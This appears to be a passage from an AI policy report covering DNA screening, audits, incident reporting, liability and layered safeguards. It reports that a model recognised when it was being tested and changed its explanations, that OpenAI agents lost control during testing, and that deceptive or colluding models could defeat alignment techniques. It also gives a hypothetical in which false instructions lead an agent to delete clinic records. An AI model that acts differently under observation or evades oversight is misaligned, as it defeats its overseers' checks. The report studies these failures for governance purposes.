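The second is a check of the customer, in which the company confirms who the buyer is, where they work and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the DNA. A vaccine laboratory with the right permits can receive a sequence that the company would refuse to send to an unknown buyer at a private address. If an order looks suspicious, the company can also alert the police.

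Screening works the same way whichever AI model the buyer used, if any, so it is still valuable after biological knowledge has spread to open-weight models. It is also fairly cheap. Many of the largest manufacturers have screened voluntarily since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, and non-profit organisations now offer free screening software. But careful companies still have to pay expert staff and, like careful hosts of AI models, can lose customers to less careful competitors. This is the usual argument for requiring screening by law.

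### Where the law on screening stands

In early 2026, no law in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom required every DNA manufacturer to screen its orders.

The United States tied the screening of synthetic DNA orders to federal funding. A 2024 White House framework required researchers with federal grants to buy only from manufacturers that declared they screened orders, but it did not cover buyers without federal money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration again called for a screening requirement tied to federal funding, and also for a way for manufacturers to share information about suspicious customers. Early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to require manufacturers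 themselves to screen orders.

The European Commission proposed a similar duty in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states to become law. The British government published guidance on good screening in October 2024, but companies do not have to follow it.

A duty on DNA manufacturers would be stronger than a condition on grants, because the people most likely to misuse DNA are unlikely to be buying it with federal research grants. It would also be easier to enforce, because a regulator would inspect a limited number of companies instead of checking every laboratory's purchases.

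### What screening can miss

Even a legal duty would leave several gaps:

- A buyer can look for a manufacturer in a country without rules.
- Manufacturers generally do not know what a customer has ordered elsewhere.
- Some laboratories own benchtop machines that make DNA on site, so no outside company sees the order unless the machine's maker has built in a check.
- Databases are best at recognising known dangers and may miss something new.

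The checks also fail too often. In a test the FBI knew about, researchers connected with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 manufacturers, and 36 sent them. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and turning such material into a virus takes considerable skill. Still, a voluntary system that misses so many orders for a well-known pathogen needs independent testing as well as written standards.

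In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The team worked entirely on computers and did not make any of the proteins. It warned the software's makers before publishing, and they improved their products, which then caught about 97% of the designs considered most likely to work. This was much like the response to a well-handled software flaw, and it helped that a few suppliers could update the tools that many manufacturers use. The improved software still missed about 3% of those designs, which is a reason to check customers as well as sequences.

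### Detecting and treating a disease

If an attack gets past every check, the next defence is to detect it early. Disease surveillance includes doctors' reports, laboratory tests and wastewater analysis, which can reveal an infection before many people see a doctor. Most of these systems look for particular known diseases. Broader genetic sequencing of samples could pick up an unfamiliar one, but it costs more and experts have to interpret the results.

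Responding to an outbreak a few weeks earlier can mean far fewer infections. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infected people and doubles every week. A government that responds after eight weeks faces 25,600 infections, while one that responds after five weeks faces 3,200. Real outbreaks do not grow so regularly, but an early response helps in much the same way whether the disease is natural or deliberately released.

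Medical countermeasures, which are vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment, reduce the damage from an outbreak but are slow to develop. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December, which was exceptionally fast for a new vaccine. In 2021 the G7 countries endorsed a goal of 100 days. The outbreak above would still double about 14 times in that period, so other measures would have to slow the disease first. Masks, clean indoor air and stockpiled drugs help because they can be ready before anyone knows which pathogen is coming.

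This preparation depends on governments, which do not always keep it up. In August 2025, the US health department ended 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. An AI company's safety framework could not replace that kind of manufacturing capacity.

### How the two fields differ

The two kinds of defence fail in different places, so the same amount of warning is worth more in one than in the other.

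| | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of repair | Days or weeks for many patches; years for cryptography and old equipment | Months to update screening software; most of a year for the fastest new vaccine |
| Number of actors | Thousands of software projects and everyone who runs their programs | A limited number of DNA manufacturers, but health services in every country |
| Cost | Finding flaws is cheap; repair and installation need skilled staff | Screening is cheap; surveillance and spare vaccine capacity are expensive and often sit idle |
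| Recovery | Often possible from backups, except for stolen secrets and physical harm | Health services can contain an outbreak but cannot reverse deaths |

If a hacking capability takes six months longer to spread, maintainers can repair a great deal of software in that time, provided that they have help and operators install the patches. Six months is too short to develop and manufacture a vaccine against a new disease, even at the pace of the Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Delaying the spread of a biological capability is therefore most useful for measures that do not depend on knowing the pathogen, such as screening and stockpiles of protective equipment.

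DNA screening is easier to require by law than software updates because far fewer companies are involved. Almost no law could make every business in a country replace its old software within a year, so subsidies or automatic updates will often achieve more than penalties. DNA manufacturers are few enough for a regulator to identify each one. A law requiring them to screen orders would cover much of the supply at a modest cost, and legislators could pass it before there is agreement on how dangerous the latest AI model is.

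The main reason to accept stricter controls in biology is that biological attacks are harder to recover from than cyberattacks. A company can usually restore its files after a break-in. The difference is one of degree, since an attack on a hospital's computers can also kill patients, but victims of a cyberattack do not normally pass the harm on to others, as people infected with a disease can. Limits on the most dangerous biological help from AI models can therefore be worthwhile even if they stop only a few attempts, whereas extra money for cyber defence is often better spent on the people who write and install patches.

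## Audits, incident reports, liability and public expertise

Hospitals, software makers and DNA manufacturers can prepare for a new AI capability only if they hear about it in time, and developers hold much of what they need to know. Audits, incident reports and government tests can reveal some of that information and show whether it is true. Courts can also make a company pay for harm it has caused, whether or not a frontier law covers it.

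### What an auditor would examine

A model tester asks a model to do dangerous things and records whether it does them. An auditor also checks whether the company released the same model it tested, whether a manager overruled a worrying result, and who could copy the weights.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would compare a company's practices with its public claims, its own policies, the law and industry best practice. To do this, they might need to interview staff and have access to internal incident reports, minutes of meetings, records of how the company used its computing power, and versions of a model without safeguards.

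Audits differ in how much they can establish, so Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Basis for the conclusions | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Largely what the company tells them | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems |
| 2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Mostly direct evidence from the areas they sample | Problems elsewhere; long-running concealment |
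| 3 | Continuous, over several years; several million dollars a year | Full access, including records of all major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Technical checks designed to work even if the company cheats | Completely new methods of evasion |

Level 1 matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think level 3 would be very difficult today and level 4 impossible. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate models and could gain from a larger market for audits, but they are frank about what each kind of audit would miss.

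An audit is a small expense for a frontier developer. A $1 million audit would cost a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold 0.2% of its revenue. But in Illinois, where annual audits become compulsory in 2028, the maximum fine for a first violation is also $1 million, so a company that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it saved.

Audits also go out of date because developers change their models often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that each conclusion apply to a stated version of the model and expire automatically after a major change.

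### OpenAI's outside assessors

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that will examine its work from the inside. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Depending on the task, the assessors can see source code, training data and monitoring systems, which outsiders rarely see.

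OpenAI keeps a good deal of control, however. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but much of this comes from the assessors' own announcements.) Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would make it hard for employees to give the assessors bad news in confidence. OpenAI also redacts confidential information before the assessors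 publish.

OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It may do so, but level 2 auditors have to assume that the areas they sample are representative, which is hard when the company picks the people they interview.

Good access is of little use if investigators don't have enough time. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated OpenAI. They had six days on site, Mother Jones reports, and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

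### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who depends on a developer for its next contract has an incentive to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories instead had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.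 The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered. Measuring emissions is also much easier than judging whether a model is safe. Still, the experiment is good evidence that who hires the auditor can affect both the report and the company's behaviour.

California's two auditing laws of September 2026 deal with part of the problem. According to Mondaq, AB 1405 requires auditors who check compliance with state law to register from 2029. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. But audits remain optional, and a company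 that wants one can still choose and pay the auditor.

In November a panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended going further, though its proposals are not yet law. The state would license these organisations, revoke the licences of any that lost their independence, and consider assigning auditors to companies itself. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that auditors would also give state regulators their unredacted findings, so regulators could see what a developer had removed from the public version.

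Some people will distrust the auditors even if they are independent of the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This new body could also handle complaints of political bias, provided that both the companies and their critics accepted it.

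### What California's incident reports have revealed

An audit examines a company at chosen times, while an incident report is supposed to arrive whenever something goes wrong. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can also send reports, but they cannot read others' reports. According to CalMatters (2025), the state will share the reports, possibly with redactions, with the governor and legislators, but will not release them in response to public records requests.

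This secrecy has a purpose, since others might use a detailed report to repeat an attack. But it makes the law's first year hard to judge, and the office's first anonymised annual summary is not due until 2027.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the reasons for them, and government bodies check what they say. The report calls the law a critical first step, but concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. (Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

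California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives a better idea of how much the state did not know. The Attorney General sued on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found (NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)).

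If the figures are right, OpenAI had kept at least 53 incidents from the public. It may not have broken SB 53, because the law counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. The expert panel would widen the reporting duty and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Widening the duty seems more important, because a shorter deadline makes no difference to incidents that a company does not have to report. It also makes no difference to incidents the company has not noticed, which is a good reason to let victims report too.

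### Incidents outside the largest developers

Rules that require reports only from frontier developers miss much of what happens after release. Suppose twenty small firms use an agent built on the same open-weight model, and the agent misreads a certain kind of invoice and pays the wrong account. Each firm loses money once and treats it as bad luck. An office that received all twenty reports could see the pattern and warn the model's other users. The developer might never hear about the errors, and Illinois would not hear about them from the firms, because it takes incident reports only from large developers.

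Aviation collects this kind of information from a wider range of sources. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for reporting near misses, open to pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew as well as to airlines and manufacturers. An AI version could accept voluntary reports from anyone and make reporting mandatory only for hosts and deployers that had a serious incident. If every business had to report every chatbot error, the important reports would be hard to find among the trivial ones.

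Legislators would still need to define "serious". In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points to a 2022 federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of the incidents those companies must report.

### Protecting the people who report

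Some facts come out only because an employee reveals them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) observes that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

SB 53's protection for employees who work on catastrophic risks matters most when a company is doing something dangerous but legal, because ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report a breach of the law. It does not cover everyone who might see the danger. In Anthropic's 2026 testing incidents, the mistakes were in an outside partner's systems, and a contractor who noticed such a mistake would have less protection than an Anthropic employee. The California panel recommended protecting contractors and former employees too, but that would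 still leave out workers at hosts and deployers.

Legal protection also can't remove the fear of losing a job. OpenAI recently dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, and they later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise to give outside assessors the same access as employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. These facts don't show that OpenAI dismissed them for raising concerns, but other employees may draw that conclusion. A whistleblower law therefore works best with a confidential route to someone outside the company.

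### What government testers can and cannot do

Governments can also employ their own experts, like those at CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute who tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. Government testers have some advantages over private auditors because they don't need a developer's fees, can draw on classified intelligence and weapons experts, and can warn other agencies about what they find.

Tests are also limited in what they can measure. A tester can count how many steps of a simulated attack a model completes, but Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, two of the dangers that frontier rules are supposed to address. A government also needs access to unreleased models, as well as people who understand the latest research, most of whom work for the developers.

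These problems would matter more if testing became compulsory. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI did not finish the evaluation by a deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

Suppose the deadline is four weeks, one team needs all four to evaluate a model, and CAISI has three teams. It could then evaluate 39 models a year. If five developers each release four models a year, it would need to evaluate only 20. But developers often release models close together to compete with one another. If all five released a model in the same month, two models would reach the public without a finished evaluation, and a developer that expected a poor result could deliberately release its model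 in a busy month.

Hiring more staff or requiring developers to wait until the evaluation is finished would reduce this problem, but if developers had to wait, an understaffed agency could delay useful products for months. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. That would give the testers real power but also make their mistakes more serious.

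OpenAI's blueprint would also have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it tests. Khan regards this as a quick way to fill a gap in expertise, but notes that the government could acquire the expertise itself. Because there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess, she thinks a government-run system might be more independent than a new industry of private assessors and faster to set up. She also warns Congress not to cancel state laws before the federal replacement can work, because developers might otherwise face neither for several years.

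### One attack and three possible defendants

The duties discussed so far apply before harm occurs or soon after. Under liability law, someone who causes harm may have to compensate the victims. Liability doesn't depend on a computing threshold, so it can apply to small deployers as well as frontier developers. Companies may also be more careful if they know they could have to pay.

In a hypothetical case in the United States, a developer publishes an open-weight model. A small company uses it to build an agent that maintains computers for medical clinics, and gives the agent an administrator's password. An anonymous attacker uses a separate copy of the model, with its safeguards removed, to find a way to send the agent false instructions, which cause it to delete the clinics' records. The clinics lose $30 million, and one patient receives the wrong drug and is injured.

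The clinics could sue for negligence. They would have to show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused their loss.

- The attacker is plainly responsible, but the clinics cannot sue someone they cannot find. Even if the police identified the attacker, there might be no money to recover.
- The deployer is the easiest target. It gave the agent more access than it needed and did not require a person to approve the deletion of records. It might still point to a clause in its contract that limits what it owes.
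- The developer is a harder case. Courts are often reluctant to blame one party for another's deliberate crime, though less so when the crime was foreseeable. The clinics might argue that the developer knew users could remove the safeguards and published the model anyway. The developer could answer that the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's model and done the same damage.

Safety frameworks and audits could affect the claim against the developer. If most developers test how a model behaves without safeguards before publishing it, a court may treat a failure to do so as evidence of carelessness. According to Mondaq, under SB 813 the fact that a company was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by its model, so courts decide how much weight to give it.

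Under product liability, the victim generally has to show that the product was defective when it left the maker, but not always that the maker was careless. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Where it does, the injured patient would have a better claim than the clinics, because product liability usually covers injuries and damaged property but not purely financial losses. The developer would also argue that the attacker had altered its model. A 2024 European Union directive expressly treats software as a product, but only individuals, not businesses, can claim compensation under it, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

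Who pays also depends on how a court divides the blame. Suppose it assigns 60% to the attacker, 30% to the deployer and 10% to the developer, and the deployer has $2 million in assets and $5 million in insurance. If each defendant owes only its own share, the clinics receive $7 million from the deployer, which is all it has, and $3 million from the developer. They bear the other $20 million themselves. If the law instead lets them collect the whole loss from any defendant, the developer has to pay the remaining $23 million. California broadly takes the second approach to financial losses, but with many exceptions.

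Making the developer pay the damages that others at fault cannot pay would give it a strong reason to be careful about what it publishes. It could also discourage the release of useful models, since the developer in this case would pay far more than its share of the blame would justify.

The lawsuit against OpenAI avoids some of these difficulties because the state is the plaintiff. The suit relies on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, and most of its argument concerns OpenAI's own conduct during testing. The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of any money wrongly obtained, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The state may count violations differently, such as by the number of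 misleading statements, but the court orders could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

### Losses too large to pay for

Liability is weakest for the catastrophes that frontier laws are meant to prevent, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

If a model created a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a pandemic costing $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year. A safeguard that removed the danger for $100 million a year would be well worth having. But a developer with $20 billion in assets can lose at most $20 billion in court, so its expected legal loss would be only $20 million a year. Counting legal costs alone, the developer would save money by leaving the safeguard out, though its managers may care about more than legal costs. A worse catastrophe might also leave no functioning court to hear a claim.

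Insurance can spread losses among many companies, and an insurer may insist on an audit before it offers cover. But insurers do best with many small, independent risks. If 10,000 shops each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million fire, an insurer can expect to pay about $100 million every year. If 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in it costs each of them $1 million at once, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. It would also have little history from which to estimate the probability of such a flaw.

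Insurers therefore limit how much they will pay, and some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide these requests quickly, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. A hospital or ministry would then at least know whether anyone would compensate it.

Nuclear power has a partial solution. American reactor operators must buy roughly $500 million of private insurance for each site, and after a serious accident they would all contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to cover anything beyond that. A shared fund for AI would give frontier developers a reason to watch one another's safety. But it would still cover only a small part of a $1 trillion loss, and a developer that doesn't pay into the fund could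 cause that loss.

### Licensed private regulators

If agencies lack experts and courts act too late, governments could license private organisations to do some of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield, who has also proposed registering models and agents, developed this idea of "regulatory markets" with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, the government sets the level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve it. Companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licences of those that fail to achieve the required level of safety.

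Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme in which a developer could ask a government-authorised private body to certify that it meets a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect the developer from ordinary civil claims when customers misused its models. The developer would still have to follow other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection. Ball argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that several approaches to AI safety should be tried at once because nobody yet knows which is best.

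Part of the cost would fall on victims. If the developer in the clinic case had this protection and it covered the attack, the clinics would lose their claim against the only defendant with enough money to pay and be left with the deployer's $7 million. The bargain is worthwhile only if certification prevents more harm than the threat of a lawsuit would have.

California considered such a bargain but abandoned it. The first version of SB 813 gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by models that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version only made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). The law Newsom signed has neither provision. In August 2026, legislators also removed a proposed state commission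 and state safety standards, which the software industry group BSA welcomed. Because the law doesn't require audits or offer strong legal protection in return for them, developers have little reason to seek an audit under it, except that the audit might help them in a lawsuit.

The main danger of a market in regulation is that regulators will compete to be lenient. Suppose one requires four months of tests costing $20 million and another requires two weeks costing $1 million. If both regulators' certificates give the same legal protection, a developer in a hurry will choose the second. The stricter regulator must then relax its tests or lose customers. Credit-rating agencies faced similar pressure before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that wanted high ratings for risky mortgage investments could choose among them.

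Ball includes safeguards against such a race, and government oversight of the private bodies is central to both proposals. But regulators are hard to judge by their results when the harm is rare. If a lenient regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance, the lenient regulator has about a 95% chance of a clean record after five years and the strict one has about a 99.5% chance. The government would therefore have to inspect the regulators' methods as well as their records, which requires some of the public expertise that private regulation was supposed to replace.

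California's panel, which included Hadfield, suggested a version with less risk of leniency. Licensed organisations would turn the state's standards into tests, and officials could decide which organisation examined which company, so that developers could no longer choose the easiest examiner. The examiners would also have less reason to become cheaper or faster, but that seems an acceptable drawback for tests meant to prevent a catastrophe.

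## When several layers reduce risk and when they do not

Many proposals combine developer rules with audits, faster patching, DNA screening and other measures, because any one of these can fail. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that a single failure does not lead to harm. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both appeal to this idea when they describe their safety work. But extra safeguards add much protection only if they tend to fail at different times.

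### Independent and shared failures

Suppose a criminal who wants to use a hosted model to rob a company has to get past the host's identity check, the host's filter and the company's own security, and each of these fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, so that one failing makes the others no more likely to fail, all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attempts. That is an average of one success in 1,000 attempts, compared with 100 with only one safeguard.

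Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a flaw in software that all three use, disables all of them 5% of the time. Each still fails 10% of the time overall, so when the shared cause is absent each must fail about 5.3% of the time. The chance that all three fail together is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

About 50 attempts in 1,000 succeed, 50 times as many as before. Someone who tested each safeguard separately would measure a 10% failure rate in both cases, so they could not tell the two cases apart.

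A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the chance of total failure only from 5.01% to 5.00%. A safeguard that failed half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to 2.5%. A mediocre safeguard that works differently can therefore be more useful than a good one that resembles those already in place.

Attackers can make shared failures worse because they choose when to act. A shared flaw that is open five per cent of the time is open for about 18 days a year. A criminal who can tell which days those are will save every attempt for them, and every attempt will succeed.

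Safeguards also have to guard the same route to harm. DNA screening, for example, does not back up a bank's fraud checks. Some apparent layers are copies of one another. From January 2027, California, New York and Illinois could all require a large developer to report the same serious incident. The second and third reports would add paperwork but very little safety, because all three depend on the developer's staff noticing the incident.

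### Safeguards that developers build into models

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses among seven techniques for making models behave as intended. For each technique, they considered seven conditions under which it might fail.

The three techniques that fit most easily into the way companies already train models share five of those seven conditions. In the first, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. In the second, an AI system does the rating. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three might fail if the model learned early on to pretend to be well behaved, or if judging an answer were about as hard as producing it, so a company that used all three would have fewer independent safeguards than it seemed to.

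Other combinations seem better in theory. In "debate", two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but could fail if the two systems colluded. In "representation engineering", researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. Collusion would not affect this technique, but it might fail if a model had become deceptive early. Both techniques clearly fail under only one of the seven conditions, when a model generalises dangerously from its safety training. That condition threatens six of the seven techniques.

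Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reasoned from how the techniques work and did not measure how often the techniques fail together. Nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model. The analysis leaves out monitoring, safety tests and government controls, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because these differ greatly from training. That is a good reason to put some safeguards outside the developer, provided those safeguards don't depend on the developer in some other way.

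### What could disable several layers at once

One plausible shared cause of failure is that the same few companies supply the models, the monitoring tools and the expertise. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) have begun to trace such dependencies in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, using more than 13,000 public documents that mention about 9,700 organisations. They warn that where a few actors control something many others need, a local failure can spread through the whole system. The June export directive was a small example, because a hospital that used Anthropic's Fable to check its code, watch its network and analyse attacks would have lost all three defences on the same day.

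A model can also have blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how, when similar models write, defend and test a program, a model tends to overlook the same flaws it tends to write.

Using a competitor's model as the checker helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, and that a model acting as a judge favours models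 like itself. Multiple-choice questions are very different from network security, and the models tested are now old, but the trend is worrying for anyone who plans to have one AI system supervise another.

Correlated safeguards can still be worth having. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write the same missile-defence program many times. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 versions that passed an initial check. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Even so, taking the majority answer from groups of three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the groups never failed. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so a clearer specification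 might have improved every version.

Safety measures can share an untested assumption in the same way. Developers, auditors and government testers all tend to assume that a model behaves the same under test as in use. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had begun to recognise when researchers were watching it and changed its explanations accordingly. On an internal safety test, Astra's rate of bad outcomes was 3.4%, down from 18.8% for its predecessor. That result is less reassuring if the model can recognise tests, and other testers using similar methods may get the same misleading result.

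The last shared cause is a public agency with too few staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, the American testing centre (now renamed CAISSI), has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that no one in the federal government or the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. If Congress asked such a centre to test models, set standards for auditors and warn hospitals about new dangers, the law would appear to create three layers, but losing a few experts would weaken all of them.

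Under the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), the main international statement of nuclear safety policy, defence in depth requires each level of protection to be effective independently of the others. AI policy has no comparable requirement. A simple one would be to list, for every proposed safeguard, the companies, models and assumptions it shares with the others.

### When an extra layer adds risk

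After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. An extra guard might be a thief's accomplice, guards might relax because they relied on one another, or managers might take greater risks because they felt well protected. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan later simulated a simplified security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of these three mechanisms.

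A safety measure for AI has already caused harm, since the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests of dangerous capabilities. Giving auditors access to a model could also cause harm if they hold copies of its weights, which could be stolen. If every organisation with a copy has a 2% chance of losing it to a thief each year, the annual chance of a theft rises from 2% when only the developer has a copy to about 11% when five auditors have copies too. Auditors can avoid most of this added risk by working on the developer's machines, although the developer then has more control over what they see.

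### Who is responsible when many share the task

Sagan's worry about guards who rely on one another also applies to companies. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 10% of dangerous faults. Two equally careful reviewers working independently would both miss only 1%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and misses 40%, they both miss 16%, which is more than one careful reviewer would miss alone. In this example, adding a second reviewer lets more faults through once each misses more than about 32%.

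Some evidence suggests that people in AI supply chains do think this way. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the “AI supply chain”*, interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often did not see the questions in responsible AI guidelines as theirs to answer. Each worked on one component of a product that many people helped build. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which every company can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds the same problem inside single organisations, where several teams can share responsibility and leave no one answerable.

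This objection is serious for a vague duty on everyone to take reasonable care, but much weaker if each organisation has a separate task. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing duties according to what each company contributes, knows, controls and can prevent, while one regulated organisation remains primarily responsible. Similarly, under nuclear law, the licensed operator of a plant cannot delegate its responsibility for safety, regardless of how often inspectors visit.

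For AI, different organisations would have to be responsible at different stages. The developer could be responsible for a model's behaviour before release, the host for misuse on its servers, and the deployer for the permissions it gives an agent. A clean audit would not relieve any of them of its duty. Regulators can already hold one company responsible for its own part. The US Federal Communications Commission fined Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Biden's voice. The phone company could have stopped the calls, whoever had made the model.

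### Resilience as an excuse

Better public defences could give politicians and companies a reason to weaken developer rules. Suppose a hospital programme halves the success rate of cyberattacks, and a developer responds by relaxing its checks, which lets four times as many attackers use its model. The number of successful attacks then doubles.

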